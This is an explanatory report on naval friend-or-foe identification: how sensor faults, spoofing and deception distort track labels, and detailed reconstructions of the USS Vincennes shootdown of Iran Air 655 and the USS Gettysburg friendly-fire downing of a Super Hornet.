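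By comparison, 0.36% of the vessels were involved in events consistent with false satellite-navigation signals, and 0.91% in events consistent with jamming. The researchers could not confirm the cause of individual events. Even so, ordinary data faults affected far more vessels than interference did, although interference was known to be present in that area at the time.

When a data link fails, friendly position reports stop arriving. A crew unaware of the failure may take the missing reports as a sign that an aircraft is not friendly. Park and colleagues' software guards against a similar mistake. When messages from several ships stop at once, it checks whether messages are still arriving from other areas. If none are, the receiver is probably at fault, and the software discards the event.

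### What a broken interrogator does to the probabilities

The Bayesian example concerned an aircraft that was closing on the ship and had not answered its encrypted IFF query. The priors were 60% friend, 38% neutral and 2% hostile, and only about 5% of friends failed to reply. Now suppose that a fault in the ship's interrogator makes it miss many more replies. If friends appear silent a fraction $f$ of the time, the probability that this aircraft is a friend is

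$$P(\text{friend}) = \frac{0.6 \times f \times 0.2}{0.6 \times f \times 0.2 + 0.038 + 0.016}$$

The products for neutral and hostile aircraft remain 0.038 and 0.016, as in the original example, because those aircraft could not have given a valid reply anyway.

| Friends that appear silent | Friend | Neutral | Hostile | Break-even ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (working interrogator) | 10% | 63% | 27% | 2.75 |
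| 50% | 53% | 33% | 14% | 6.1 |
| 90% | 67% | 23% | 10% | 9.1 |

Software that has no information about the fault reports the figures in the first row in all three cases. With the worst fault, it gives a 10% chance that the aircraft is friendly, when the correct figure is 67%. It would also advise firing if missing an attacker were three times as bad as hitting a harmless aircraft, when it should do so only if missing an attacker were at least nine times as bad.

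The error is larger if the authorities have closed the airspace to civilian flights. If 98% of aircraft are friendly and 2% are hostile, the software would report a 62% chance that the aircraft is hostile. If the interrogator is missing 90% of friendly replies, the correct chance is about 8%.

A sensor's condition is therefore evidence about every track it observes. A ship can check that condition by querying aircraft it already knows to be friendly, for instance from their Link 16 position reports. Suppose a fault bad enough to lose 90% of replies is present 1% of the time. If one known friend fails to reply, the probability of such a fault rises to 15%. If two fail, it rises to 77%, and if three fail, to 98%. The interrogator might instead be working properly and all three aircraft might have the wrong key. This may make little difference to the label, since a missing reply is weak evidence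 that an aircraft is not friendly in either case.

Operators can check for faults with a known friendly aircraft or, if none is nearby, with a test transponder that gives a known reply. Neither check reveals a fault that affects only some directions, such as a mast blocking the beam, unless the aircraft or transponder is in one of those directions.

### Deception and what defenders can check

An opponent can cause many of the same errors on purpose. The table outlines the main methods, and an earlier section described another, which is to design inputs that mislead a neural network.

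| Deception | What the crew may see | Possible wrong label | What the crew can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Echoes disappear in some directions, or the radar loses their range | A known track returns as "pending" or "unknown" | Radars on ships in other positions |
| False echoes | An object where there is none | "Hostile" for empty air | Whether a different kind of sensor finds it, and whether it moves as a real object could |
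| Decoys | A harmless object that resembles a dangerous one | "Hostile", or "missile" as the type | Several kinds of evidence collected over time |
| False AIS messages | A merchant ship that is elsewhere or does not exist | "Neutral" for an attacker | Radar and cameras at the reported position |
| False civil transponder data | An airliner's or cargo aircraft's identity | "Neutral" for a military aircraft | The flight plan, the track's speed, and whether the same identity is in use elsewhere |
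| Silence | No replies and no radar emissions | "Unknown" | How many harmless craft nearby are also silent |
| Imitating civil traffic | A normal route, height and speed | "Neutral" for an attacker | Where the track began, and any change in its behaviour |

A Chinese drone provides a public example of false transponder data. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the drone, which analysts identified as a Wing Loong 2, had made at least 23 flights since the previous August, mostly over the South China Sea, while transmitting other aircraft's registration numbers. It usually appeared on a public flight-tracking website as a Belarusian Il-62 cargo jet. On one flight it first used the number of a British Typhoon fighter, then switched through three more identities in about 20 minutes.

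Several checks would have exposed the false identity. On 18 November the real Il-62 took off near Belarus while the drone was using its number. The drone also spent hours flying star and hourglass patterns, which a cargo flight has no reason to do. Its speed was another clue, because a propeller-driven drone cannot match a jet's cruising speed. Diplomats and analysts told Reuters that the disguise was unlikely to fool military radars fully but could cause confusion and waste time in a conflict. China's defence ministry did not respond to questions. Liu reported in the South China Morning Post that Beijing has accused the US Air Force of using false identities at least 100 times in one year.

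Deception can succeed just by wasting the crew's time. If a crew takes 15 seconds to judge each ambiguous track, five false ones use up 75 seconds, and the low, fast object in the doctrine example would have reached the ship in about 80. An attacker also may not need to be labelled "neutral", because under weapons tight a crew is not allowed to fire on an "unknown" track either, unless it has grounds for self-defence. Keeping the evidence inconclusive can therefore protect an attacker almost as well as a convincing false identity.

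Silence on AIS is hard to interpret because harmless ships have reasons to hide too. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British office that passes security warnings to merchant ships, counted 204 full transits of the Strait of Hormuz in the week to 28 August, during a conflict in which merchant ships were under attack. Its breakdowns of ships visible on AIS cover only about 60 of those transits. If 70% of merchant ships are silent, an attacker that never transmits is only 1.4 times as likely as a merchant ship to be silent. In peacetime, when nearly every large ship transmits, silence would be much stronger evidence of an attacker. UKMTO also marked nine of the roughly 60 visible ships as having false flags, which weakens any method that infers a ship's side from its country of registration.

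### Interference at sea in 2025 and 2026

False satellite navigation signals can also cause problems for identification. AIS broadcasts the position that a ship's own receiver has calculated, usually from unencrypted GPS signals. If someone transmits a stronger imitation of those signals, which is called spoofing, a merchant ship will broadcast a false position without its crew intending to.

When a merchant ship's AIS reports a false position, a warship's radar shows an echo with no matching AIS message, which can look like a ship hiding its identity. The warship also receives an AIS message with no echo at the reported position. If an unidentified boat is near that position, the software may attach the merchant ship's name to the boat. Every ship with an AIS receiver within radio range gets the same false position. In *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the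 UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory described the result as "just chaos on your electronic chart display".

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, looked for this kind of interference in AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They predicted each ship's next position with a Kalman filter, the method that radar trackers use, and flagged ships that appeared on land, moved faster than 60 knots or jumped several kilometres from the predicted path. They then searched for places where many ships had such errors together and found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing.

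The second step separates interference from faults that affect one ship at a time, such as a broken transponder or a reused identity number. In a typical hotspot, the affected ships were registered in 30 countries, and 72% of them were displaced in the same pattern. So many unrelated crews are unlikely to have agreed to falsify their positions in the same way. When tested on 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing, the method flagged at most 1% of vessels in each.

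One hotspot was in the Red Sea, where the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in May 2025 after a spoofing incident and remained stuck for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues found the same pattern of false positions there in January, about four months before the accident. Such data could have been used to warn crews not to trust their displays in that area.

GPS interference increased when Israel and Iran fought in June 2025. The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025) cited a count of about 1,600 affected vessels by Windward, a maritime data company. At the peak, nearly a quarter of all vessels in the region had their GPS disrupted at least once in 24 hours. In the last quarter of 2025, Windward counted about 6,700 affected vessels worldwide.

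The Iran war that began on 28 February 2026 made interference worse. According to Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf*, it affected more than 1,650 vessels on 7 March alone. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens* described supertankers that seemed to circle over dry land and cargo ships that seemed to cross airports. Such errors are easy to spot, but *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reported less obvious false tracks that made ships appear to sail in straight lines towards the strait, as real traffic might.

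The counts are rough. Windward elsewhere gives more than 1,100 affected vessels in the Gulf for the first two weeks of the war, fewer than its figure for a single day in that period, so it must have counted differently. The JMIC (2026), a naval information centre for merchant shipping, described interference in early May as sporadic and lower than in March. In late August UKMTO had received only 24 reports from ships in 30 days, and 618 since January, but found 26,358 anomalous AIS positions in a single week. Voluntary reports evidently miss most of the interference, but they cluster in the same areas as the AIS anomalies, which makes it more likely that both reflect real interference.

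None of these figures measures how often a warship mislabelled a track. Warships can use encrypted military GPS signals, which are much harder to imitate, and they have better radars than merchant ships. But they still rely on AIS to identify merchant ships, so interference that doesn't affect a warship's own navigation can still corrupt its picture of other ships.

### When extra sensors fail together

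The obvious way to guard against a bad reading is to get another one. The Defense Science Board (1996), a committee that advises the Pentagon, compared identification to a layered defence, in which a harmless target comes under fire only if every layer fails to recognise it. Adding layers should make mistakes rarer, but it helps less if the layers can fail for the same reason.

Suppose that three sources each give a wrong identity 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together 0.1% of the time. If a common cause makes all three wrong 2% of the time, and the rest of their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together about 2.1% of the time, or roughly 20 times as often. With a fourth source that has the same weakness, all four will still be wrong together 2.0% of the time, compared with 0.01% if all their errors were independent.

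Merchant ships have experienced this kind of common failure. JMIC (2025) warned in October that interference around the Red Sea and the Gulf was affecting ships' electronic charts, radar plotting aids, AIS and distress radios together, because all of them took their position from satellite navigation. An officer who saw the same position on all four had therefore, in effect, checked it only once. Receivers that used the American, European and Russian satellites were also affected. JMIC advised crews to cross-check their position by traditional, non-electronic means.

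On a warship, the radar echo, the IFF reply and the AIS message come from different equipment, so agreement among them is better evidence than agreement among several ships that all rely on one network. But an error in the ship's heading or clock can still affect all three, and if software attaches them all to the wrong track, their agreement will be evidence about the wrong object.

### Weighing the countermeasures

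Cross-checking works best when it compares a claim with something the claimant does not control. BIMCO, a shipping association, warns that attackers have placed false AIS contacts near ships' planned courses to make them turn or change speed. In its *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), BIMCO tells crews to put radar and visual observation first. This helps against false contacts because a false AIS message produces no radar echo. It is less useful against a real attacker with a false identity, because the attacker does produce an echo. The crew then has to compare the claimed identity with the track's size, speed and history.

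Software that looks for impossible movement catches large, crude errors. Raymaker and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small or gradual displacements, brief episodes and interference with a single vessel, so a position that raises no alarm may still be false.

Health monitoring is probably the best value of the four remedies, because it is cheap and corrects the labels of many tracks at once. The Defense Science Board recommended deferring major improvements to the military's IFF system and concentrating on "making sure that existing Mark XII equipments really work" and that operators knew how to use them. In later tests of Mode 5, errors in published instructions initially kept Aegis from joining, which suggests that the advice remained relevant. But monitoring can reveal only faults on the defender's side, so a ship with a perfect interrogator still cannot tell a friend with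 a dead transponder from an enemy.

Waiting helps if the cause is likely to pass. A turning aircraft levels out and exposes its antenna, a multipath fade ends, and a false track made of wave echoes rarely lasts many sweeps. These changes take seconds. Satellite-navigation interference lasts far longer. The episodes that Raymaker and colleagues detected all lasted at least half an hour, with a median of 40 minutes. A crew facing a possible air attack cannot wait that long, and a wrong IFF key may last for a whole flight.

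When the crew can neither resolve the doubt nor wait, it can keep the label "unknown". The Defense Science Board describes an aircraft that does not reply to IFF as "not a friend, but not necessarily a hostile", which is all the evidence supports. The label is more useful if the display also shows the reason for the doubt, because an operator can do something about a failed interrogator but not about a target that is too far away. "Unknown" gives no protection under weapons free, so a commander who learns that IFF is failing may also need to tighten the weapons control status, although this may let more attackers through.

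## Why did USS Vincennes take an airliner for a fighter?

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes identified an aircraft over the Strait of Hormuz as an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a short scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died.

The main public source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The ship's Aegis system recorded its radar and IFF data and most of the operators' button presses, though not those of the captain and two of his senior officers. The recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily inside a civil airway and sending a civil IFF code until the missiles hit it. Several people in the combat information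 center (CIC) nevertheless believed they were tracking a diving fighter.

### What the crew expected

Washington had revised the rules of engagement after the opposite error, when the frigate USS Stark failed to fire at an attacking Iraqi jet in May 1987. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, reports that a US radar aircraft had warned Stark about the jet. The revision in effect lowered the threshold for firing. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that commanders "do not have to be shot at before responding". Fogarty lists the Stark attack among the reasons for the decision to fire on Flight 655.

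The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence staff had warned of one around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved two or three F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The F-14 was designed to fight other aircraft, but US commanders thought Iran might have adapted it to attack ships.

Recent experience also suggested that the aircraft was military. In the previous month, US ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. But the figures cover only aircraft that a ship had already found suspicious, so they are a poor guide to the traffic as a whole. Bandar Abbas was a joint civil and military airfield, and ten civil flights were due to leave it on 3 July.

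The airliner's first label was based on its origin rather than its behavior. Standing guidance told ships to label "all" tracks originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", according to a fuller release of the U.S. Department of Defense report. General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, said after the shootdown that he would have the guidance corrected.

### Seven minutes

At 06:15 GMT (09:45 in Iran), the cruiser's helicopter reported that Iranian gunboats had fired on it. Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery headed towards the boats and opened fire at 06:43. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. The control tower did not warn the pilot about the fighting.

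| Time (GMT) | Distance from ship | Recorded height and speed | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles | 900 ft | The radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 ft, 232 knots | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 ft, 303 knots | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft, 334 knots | The supervisor reports a military IFF reply and a possible F-14; another operator tags the track "F-14" on the large display |
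| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft, 350 knots | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; headquarters agrees, but wants a warning first |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft, 360 knots | Captain Will Rogers holds fire, and the ship points a fire-control radar at the aircraft |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft, 371 knots | The frigate USS Sides sends a warning; late in this minute, Rogers begins to hear that the aircraft is descending |
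| 06:54 | 12 | 12,370 ft, 380 knots | Rogers turns the firing key; two missiles launch 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 13,500 ft, 8 miles from the ship |

Rogers had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes when he decided to fire, and for most of that time his attention was on the gunboats. At 06:50 a round jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the CIC.

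The timetable should have helped the crew identify the airliner, but Cox (2018), director of the Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that they missed the flight partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the airliner was late. One officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. Nobody else in the CIC questioned the F-14 label.

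### A reply from the airfield

The F-14 label came from an IFF reply in Mode 2, which only military aircraft use. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s were sending Mode 2 code 1100, and the identification supervisor saw that code.

The military code appeared on a remote control indicator, a separate panel for querying aircraft by IFF. The panel accepted replies only from aircraft within a certain band of distances, called the range gate. The gate did not follow a selected track, so an operator had to move it by hand. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. In that time the airliner flew towards the ship, but the gate stayed near the airfield. If a military aircraft on the ground there answered a query, its code would have appeared on the panel while the airliner was still selected.

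An aircraft on the ground nearly 50 miles away would normally be below the ship's horizon, but that morning an atmospheric duct extending about 485 feet above the sea could have carried its transponder reply to the ship.

This explanation fits the recordings. The main Aegis system, which matched IFF replies to tracks, never recorded a Mode 2 reply from Flight 655, only its civil Mode 3 code, 6760. Another operator queried the aircraft again after the F-14 report and got only a Mode 3 reply. But the investigators never identified the aircraft that sent the Mode 2 reply, so the explanation is still an inference.

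Two operators also remembered seeing Mode 3 code 6675 alongside the military code. Fogarty attributed this to faulty memory, although one operator said he had written both codes on his console just before the missiles hit. If his account is right, a single military aircraft at the airfield could have sent both.

Crowe did not consider the false reply a critical error. He argued that without it, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. This argument relies heavily on a label the track received only because it came from Iran. It also leaves out the effects of the F-14 report. The ship addressed some of its warnings to an "Iranian F-14", and the admiral at headquarters took that identification into account when he agreed to the engagement.

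### Clues that fitted an airliner too

The crew took the pilot's silence as a sign that the aircraft was hostile. The ship had sent some of its warnings on the international distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilot probably was not listening to it, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two air traffic control centres. The ship sent its other warnings on a military frequency.

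According to a 1993 U.S. Naval Institute article, the Navy told international civil aviation authorities that only one warning was unmistakably meant for Flight 655. USS Sides sent it about 40 seconds before the launch, and it included the airliner's transponder code. Fogarty recommended putting the code in future warnings.

Rogers also thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre of the airway, because the airliners he had seen kept close to the centre line. But the airway extended ten miles on either side, and the ship's display showed it as a single line. The aircraft was lower than the airliners he was used to seeing, but it had just taken off, and air traffic control had assigned it a height of only 14,000 feet.

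While fighting the gunboats, Vincennes had moved to within a mile of the airway's centre line, so almost any airliner following that route would have flown towards it. Yet the fact that the aircraft was heading almost straight for the ship seemed to be the most threatening sign.

None of the three US ships detected a radar transmission from the aircraft. This did not rule out an F-14 with its radar off, but it was one reason Rogers waited instead of firing at 20 miles, as he had originally intended.

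### Why did the crew think it was descending?

The altitudes Rogers heard were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator, an enlisted operator, then began reporting over the command circuit that it was descending. About 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, Rogers gave the order to fire.

The four large screens could not show a track's current height, so Rogers relied on what people told him. His air warfare adviser had a small readout that would have shown the aircraft climbing, but passed on the coordinator's reports without checking the readout. Crist thought the adviser's last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought the report probably made no difference, because so much else was uncertain and so little time remained.

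Fogarty's main explanation is that, after the F-14 report, the coordinator may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. Fogarty calls this "scenario fulfillment". He recommended research into stress aboard such ships, which the Navy later funded.

Fogarty also offers a simpler explanation, that the coordinator mixed up range and height, or called out ranges that others heard as heights. The numbers fit this well. At 12 nautical miles, the aircraft was at about 12,000 feet. Anyone who then heard "eleven, ten, nine" as thousands of feet would have thought it was losing 1,000 feet per mile, the rate Crist gives for the false descent. The coordinator himself remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but it was at 12,950 feet.

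This does not explain why several operators remembered a height of about 7,800 feet. Fogarty points out that the airliner fell through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit it. He concluded that this was the source of at least one operator's memory.

**The changed track number.** Rogers later offered a different explanation, which Dotterway sets out. Vincennes first numbered the airliner's track 4474, while Sides numbered it 4131. When the ships exchanged data over Link 11, Aegis identified both tracks as the same aircraft and adopted 4131 without alerting the operators. A US destroyer outside the Gulf then gave the freed number, 4474, to a Navy A-6 attack aircraft descending over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship passed that track to Vincennes.

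As the airliner approached the 20-mile point, Rogers asked what track 4474 was doing. In his account, an operator typed the number instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and so read out the height and speed of the A-6.

Cox presents this as fact, while *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, calls it "one possible explanation". Fogarty concluded that no other aircraft had shared the number 4131 on the link, but this does not rule out a mix-up over the reuse of 4474. In his endorsement, Crowe said the investigation had not satisfactorily reconciled the reports of descent with the data.

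Some of the recorded evidence supports Rogers. At 06:52 an operator did call up track 4474 for five seconds. It was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots. Members of the crew later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 or 450 knots, although the airliner never exceeded about 385. Confusion with the A-6 would explain that speed better than a mix-up of range and height would.

The timing is harder to reconcile. The system dropped track 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator called it up, no later than about 06:53:45, and the false reports on the command circuit began only after that. One operator remembered mentioning a descent earlier on another circuit, when the aircraft was between 25 and 20 miles away. The A-6 could have prompted that talk of a descent, but the coordinator's final reports could not have been based on fresh readings of its track.

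The Naval Institute article also objects that, before the airliner reached 20 miles, Rogers had already announced that he intended to fire. The A-6 therefore did not cause his initial plan, but he held fire at 20 miles and could still have changed his mind.

Dotterway tested the idea statistically by leaving the reading from track 4474 out of the Aegis data. The correlation between range and height then strengthened from −0.29 to −0.997. This confirms that 4474 was a different aircraft, as its distance of 110 miles had already shown. It does not show that anyone reported its height to Rogers.

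Roberts (1992) compares the competing accounts in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* and concludes that the answer may never be known for certain. Rogers quoted a Navy medical team that found it "highly implausible" for five or more operators to misread their displays in the same way. Five psychologists who had read only the official documents told Congress that stress and complex technology had contributed to the misidentification.

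The medical team's objection is strongest if the operators reached their conclusions separately, but Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had. They were listening to shared voice circuits, so several of them may have been repeating one mistake. A mix-up of range and height seems the best explanation for the coordinator's last reports, and the A-6 may explain the speed that others remembered.

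### The view from USS Sides

USS Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and exchanged track data with it. Cox writes that the captain of Sides, Commander David Carlson, judged the aircraft to be an airliner. Carlson's own account, in the Naval Institute article, differs slightly. He had heard that the aircraft was an F-14 but correctly judged that it was not a threat, because it was slow and climbing, its radar was silent, and there was no precedent for an F-14 attacking a ship.

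Sides also pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft. Carlson said that Iranian military aircraft usually turned back when a ship did this, but this one flew on. Airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects such a radar, so the lack of a reaction was modest evidence that the aircraft was an airliner, though a determined attacker might also have ignored the radar. Vincennes also pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft and got no reaction.

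Some of Carlson's operators recognised the civil code and concluded that the aircraft was a "haj" flight, the ships' nickname for this regular service. They remembered telling the tactical action officer, who did not remember being told. Carlson learned of their conclusion only after Vincennes had fired. He had wondered why Rogers wanted to shoot, but assumed that the crew of an Aegis cruiser must have better information. He later accepted some responsibility for not challenging the identification.

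Carlson had an easier decision than Rogers because his ship, Sides, was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not going to fly over it. Sides was the only US ship there besides Vincennes with radar evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* cited officials who said that the crew of Elmer Montgomery had also seen the airliner in level flight or climbing, but Fogarty found that Montgomery never had it on radar.

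### The displays and the captain

Crowe wrote that Aegis "performed as designed" and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Focus on Aegis Electronic System* were surprised that the crew had been so certain, since the radar display showed little more than speed and height. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

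But the design also made mistakes easy. The range gate did not follow the selected track, a track number could change without an alert, and the captain's large screens did not show height. Fogarty recommended looking for a way to make the gate follow the track and reconsidering whether the screens should show height. Crowe wanted them to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and called for more work on how the displays could support rapid decisions. The official finding is therefore compatible with the criticism of the displays, because the equipment met a specification that was poor for this job.

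The crew's organisation made errors harder to catch. The air warfare adviser had the additional duty of reporting to headquarters by radio, and the officer who should have provided a second check was inexperienced. The internal voice circuits were so busy that the crew had difficulty passing information to each other.

Fogarty found no negligence and judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air warfare adviser, but the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Crowe mostly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The Naval Institute article asks how the pilot or the controllers could have known about the fighting. According to Cox, the Iranians still believe that the Americans shot the airliner down deliberately, a claim Fogarty's report rejects.

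The strongest criticism of Rogers concerns the decisions he made before the airliner took off. According to the Naval Institute article, Vincennes entered Iranian waters at about 06:40 in pursuit of the gunboats and received permission to fire at 06:41. The boats turned towards the ship only at 06:42. Rogers denied that he had been in Iranian waters, but Cox confirms that the ship crossed into them and says this violated standing orders. The public version of the investigation left out the crossing.

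By going after the boats, Rogers brought his ship closer to the airfield and had less time to identify anything that took off from it. The airliner was covering about 6 miles a minute by the end. If the cruiser had been 20 miles farther away along the same route, Rogers would have had roughly three more minutes to decide, nearly double the time he had.

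## Why did USS Gettysburg fire on its own side's aircraft?

On the night of 21 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg, a ship of the same class as Vincennes, fired missiles at two US Navy fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew mistook the fighters for anti-ship cruise missiles from the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen. One missile destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet just after its two crew had ejected, and the other narrowly missed a second Super Hornet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

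Unlike the airliner that Vincennes shot down, the Super Hornets carried both Mode 5 IFF and Link 16, so Gettysburg should have been able to recognise them as friendly.

The Navy released a redacted investigation in December 2025, which runs to 152 pages according to Air Force Times. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), by an Indian Air Force officer, reconstructs the timeline from it. The times below are in GMT (Zulu time in military usage) because press accounts differ on the local time of the shootdown, from shortly before 2 a.m. to about 3 a.m. on 22 December.

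### From the strike to the shots

The carrier Truman and its escorts entered the Red Sea on 14 December, and Gettysburg followed on the 18th. On the 21st the group attacked Houthi positions for the first time. It then spent several hours defending itself against cruise missiles and one-way attack drones, according to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*. The group's air defence commander was aboard Gettysburg and controlled the ships' missiles, while an officer aboard Truman controlled the fighters.

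| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:49 | Fighters take off to defend the group, all with working Link 16 |
| 17:11 | An E-2D radar aircraft takes off and starts a CEC network |
| 18:15 | Gettysburg reports that it has lost Link 16; the outage lasts until just after 21:00 |
| 18:17 | The strike aircraft take off |
| 18:21 | The E-2D reports three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away and sends fighters to intercept them |
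| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report that they have released their weapons; the E-2D tracks eight more threats, and some of the returning jets join the air defence |
| 21:09 | Two warships each fire at an incoming missile |
| 21:51 | The last strike aircraft lands, but some defending fighters, the tankers and the E-2D are still flying |
| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:24 or 23:25 | Gettysburg announces by radio that it is engaging, and fires its first missile |
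| About 40 seconds later | Gettysburg fires its second missile |

The Houthi attack was real. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones.

The first Super Hornet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots when Gettysburg fired. Its crew had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The second was 5 nautical miles behind it at 5,000 feet. Both crews had set up their aircraft for landing, with their electronic warfare equipment off. A descending aircraft that closes on the ships without an IFF reply can look like an attacker, as the returning fighter did in the invented doctrine example. But most anti-ship cruise missiles fly faster than 300 knots and are lower than 2,000 feet when near their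 targets.

The first crew saw the launch and assumed the missile was chasing a drone. They ejected after it turned towards them. The second crew saw the explosion and then another launch. They called mayday and accelerated with their afterburners. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, about five seconds after its motor burned out.

Gettysburg had not warned its own helicopter either. The helicopter was approaching the ship's deck, and the flash of the first launch dazzled its crew, who were wearing night-vision goggles. The ship fired its second missile while the helicopter was still close by.

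### A false belief about who was flying

Air Force Times reports that people aboard Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, but those defending and refuelling the force were still in the air after the strike aircraft landed. The Houthis had responded sooner than the group expected, so commanders gave more jets a defensive role. Gettysburg's captain told investigators that this change had surprised him, and he had called his superiors that night to raise his concern.

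Shukla writes that the crew's only copy of the plan was a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters, the zones that fighters and ship-launched missiles would share, and the ranges for handing over targets. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the investigators found that members of the CIC team did not understand when the strike would take place, how the aircraft would return, or how the Houthis might respond. Some radio messages also went unacknowledged as the aircraft came back.

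The mistaken belief that no friendly aircraft were flying was particularly harmful because it affected how the crew interpreted everything else. An operator who is sure that a contact can't be friendly has little reason to look again for an IFF reply.

The jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", a label that alone would have protected them under weapons tight. But the crew believed the tracks were missiles heading for the force, and Shukla's timeline records that the ship fired in self-defence, which the rules allow whatever a track's label.

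### The evidence that was missing

Several sources of information that could have corrected the crew's mistake were working badly. The list below combines the faults described in The Aviationist's account and in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

| Source | Fault | Possible effect on the crew's picture |
|---|---|---|
| IFF display | Showed old replies, failed to show Mode 5 replies, or produced "spiral tracks" | A friendly aircraft could reply without the operators seeing it |
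| IFF and CEC | IFF replies did not correlate with CEC | A reply could reach the ship without becoming attached to the right track |
| Link 16 | Repeated losses, and a problem with the position reports that friendly units send | The jets' own reports of who and where they were could be missing |
| The ship's main radar | The crew reduced its coverage for the helicopter landing until shortly before the shots | The ship could lose a track and its label, then detect the same aircraft as a new object |
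| The E-2D's radar | Malfunctioned | The group lost part of its view from above |

The three-hour Link 16 outage does not by itself explain the shooting, because it ended more than two hours before Gettysburg fired. But the ship also lost the link briefly and often, and investigators listed the missing position reports as a separate deficiency. The long outage may also have made it harder for the crew to keep track of which aircraft had landed.

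The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the incident, which is hard to reconcile with its own list of faults. The statement may be true in the narrow sense that the main IFF problem was in software, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that the equipment worked.

In February 2025, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that faults in the Aegis software held up three kinds of message: Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic warfare reports. The Navy had delivered the software without telling the ship about these faults. One operator received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet, but the crew then reduced the radar coverage for the helicopter, and when the ship detected the jet again, someone labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised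 the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the computer.

If Eyer is right, three apparently independent sources shared a weakness, and the same fault would have defeated the last automatic check. Eyer says Gettysburg's missile system queries a target before launch and will not fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply, but this check cannot prevent a launch if the reply is stuck elsewhere in the system.

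Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the investigation was public, so these details are less certain than the official findings. Navy officials later confirmed a software problem with IFF, which makes the general explanation more credible. Other parts of Eyer's account are less consistent with later sources. Eyer had heard that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16, but in Shukla's timeline all the defending and strike aircraft took off with working links. The jet's equipment could have failed in flight, or the ship could have failed to process its messages. Eyer also wrote that CEC was down, while the investigation quotes operators who said IFF was not correlating with it.

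### Why the crew did not know what was broken

The IFF faults were intermittent. Shukla reports that the watch officer's logbook recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day in the week before the shootdown. In the five hours before it, the system failed and had to restart five times. If the two counts are comparable, the faults had become more than twice as frequent.

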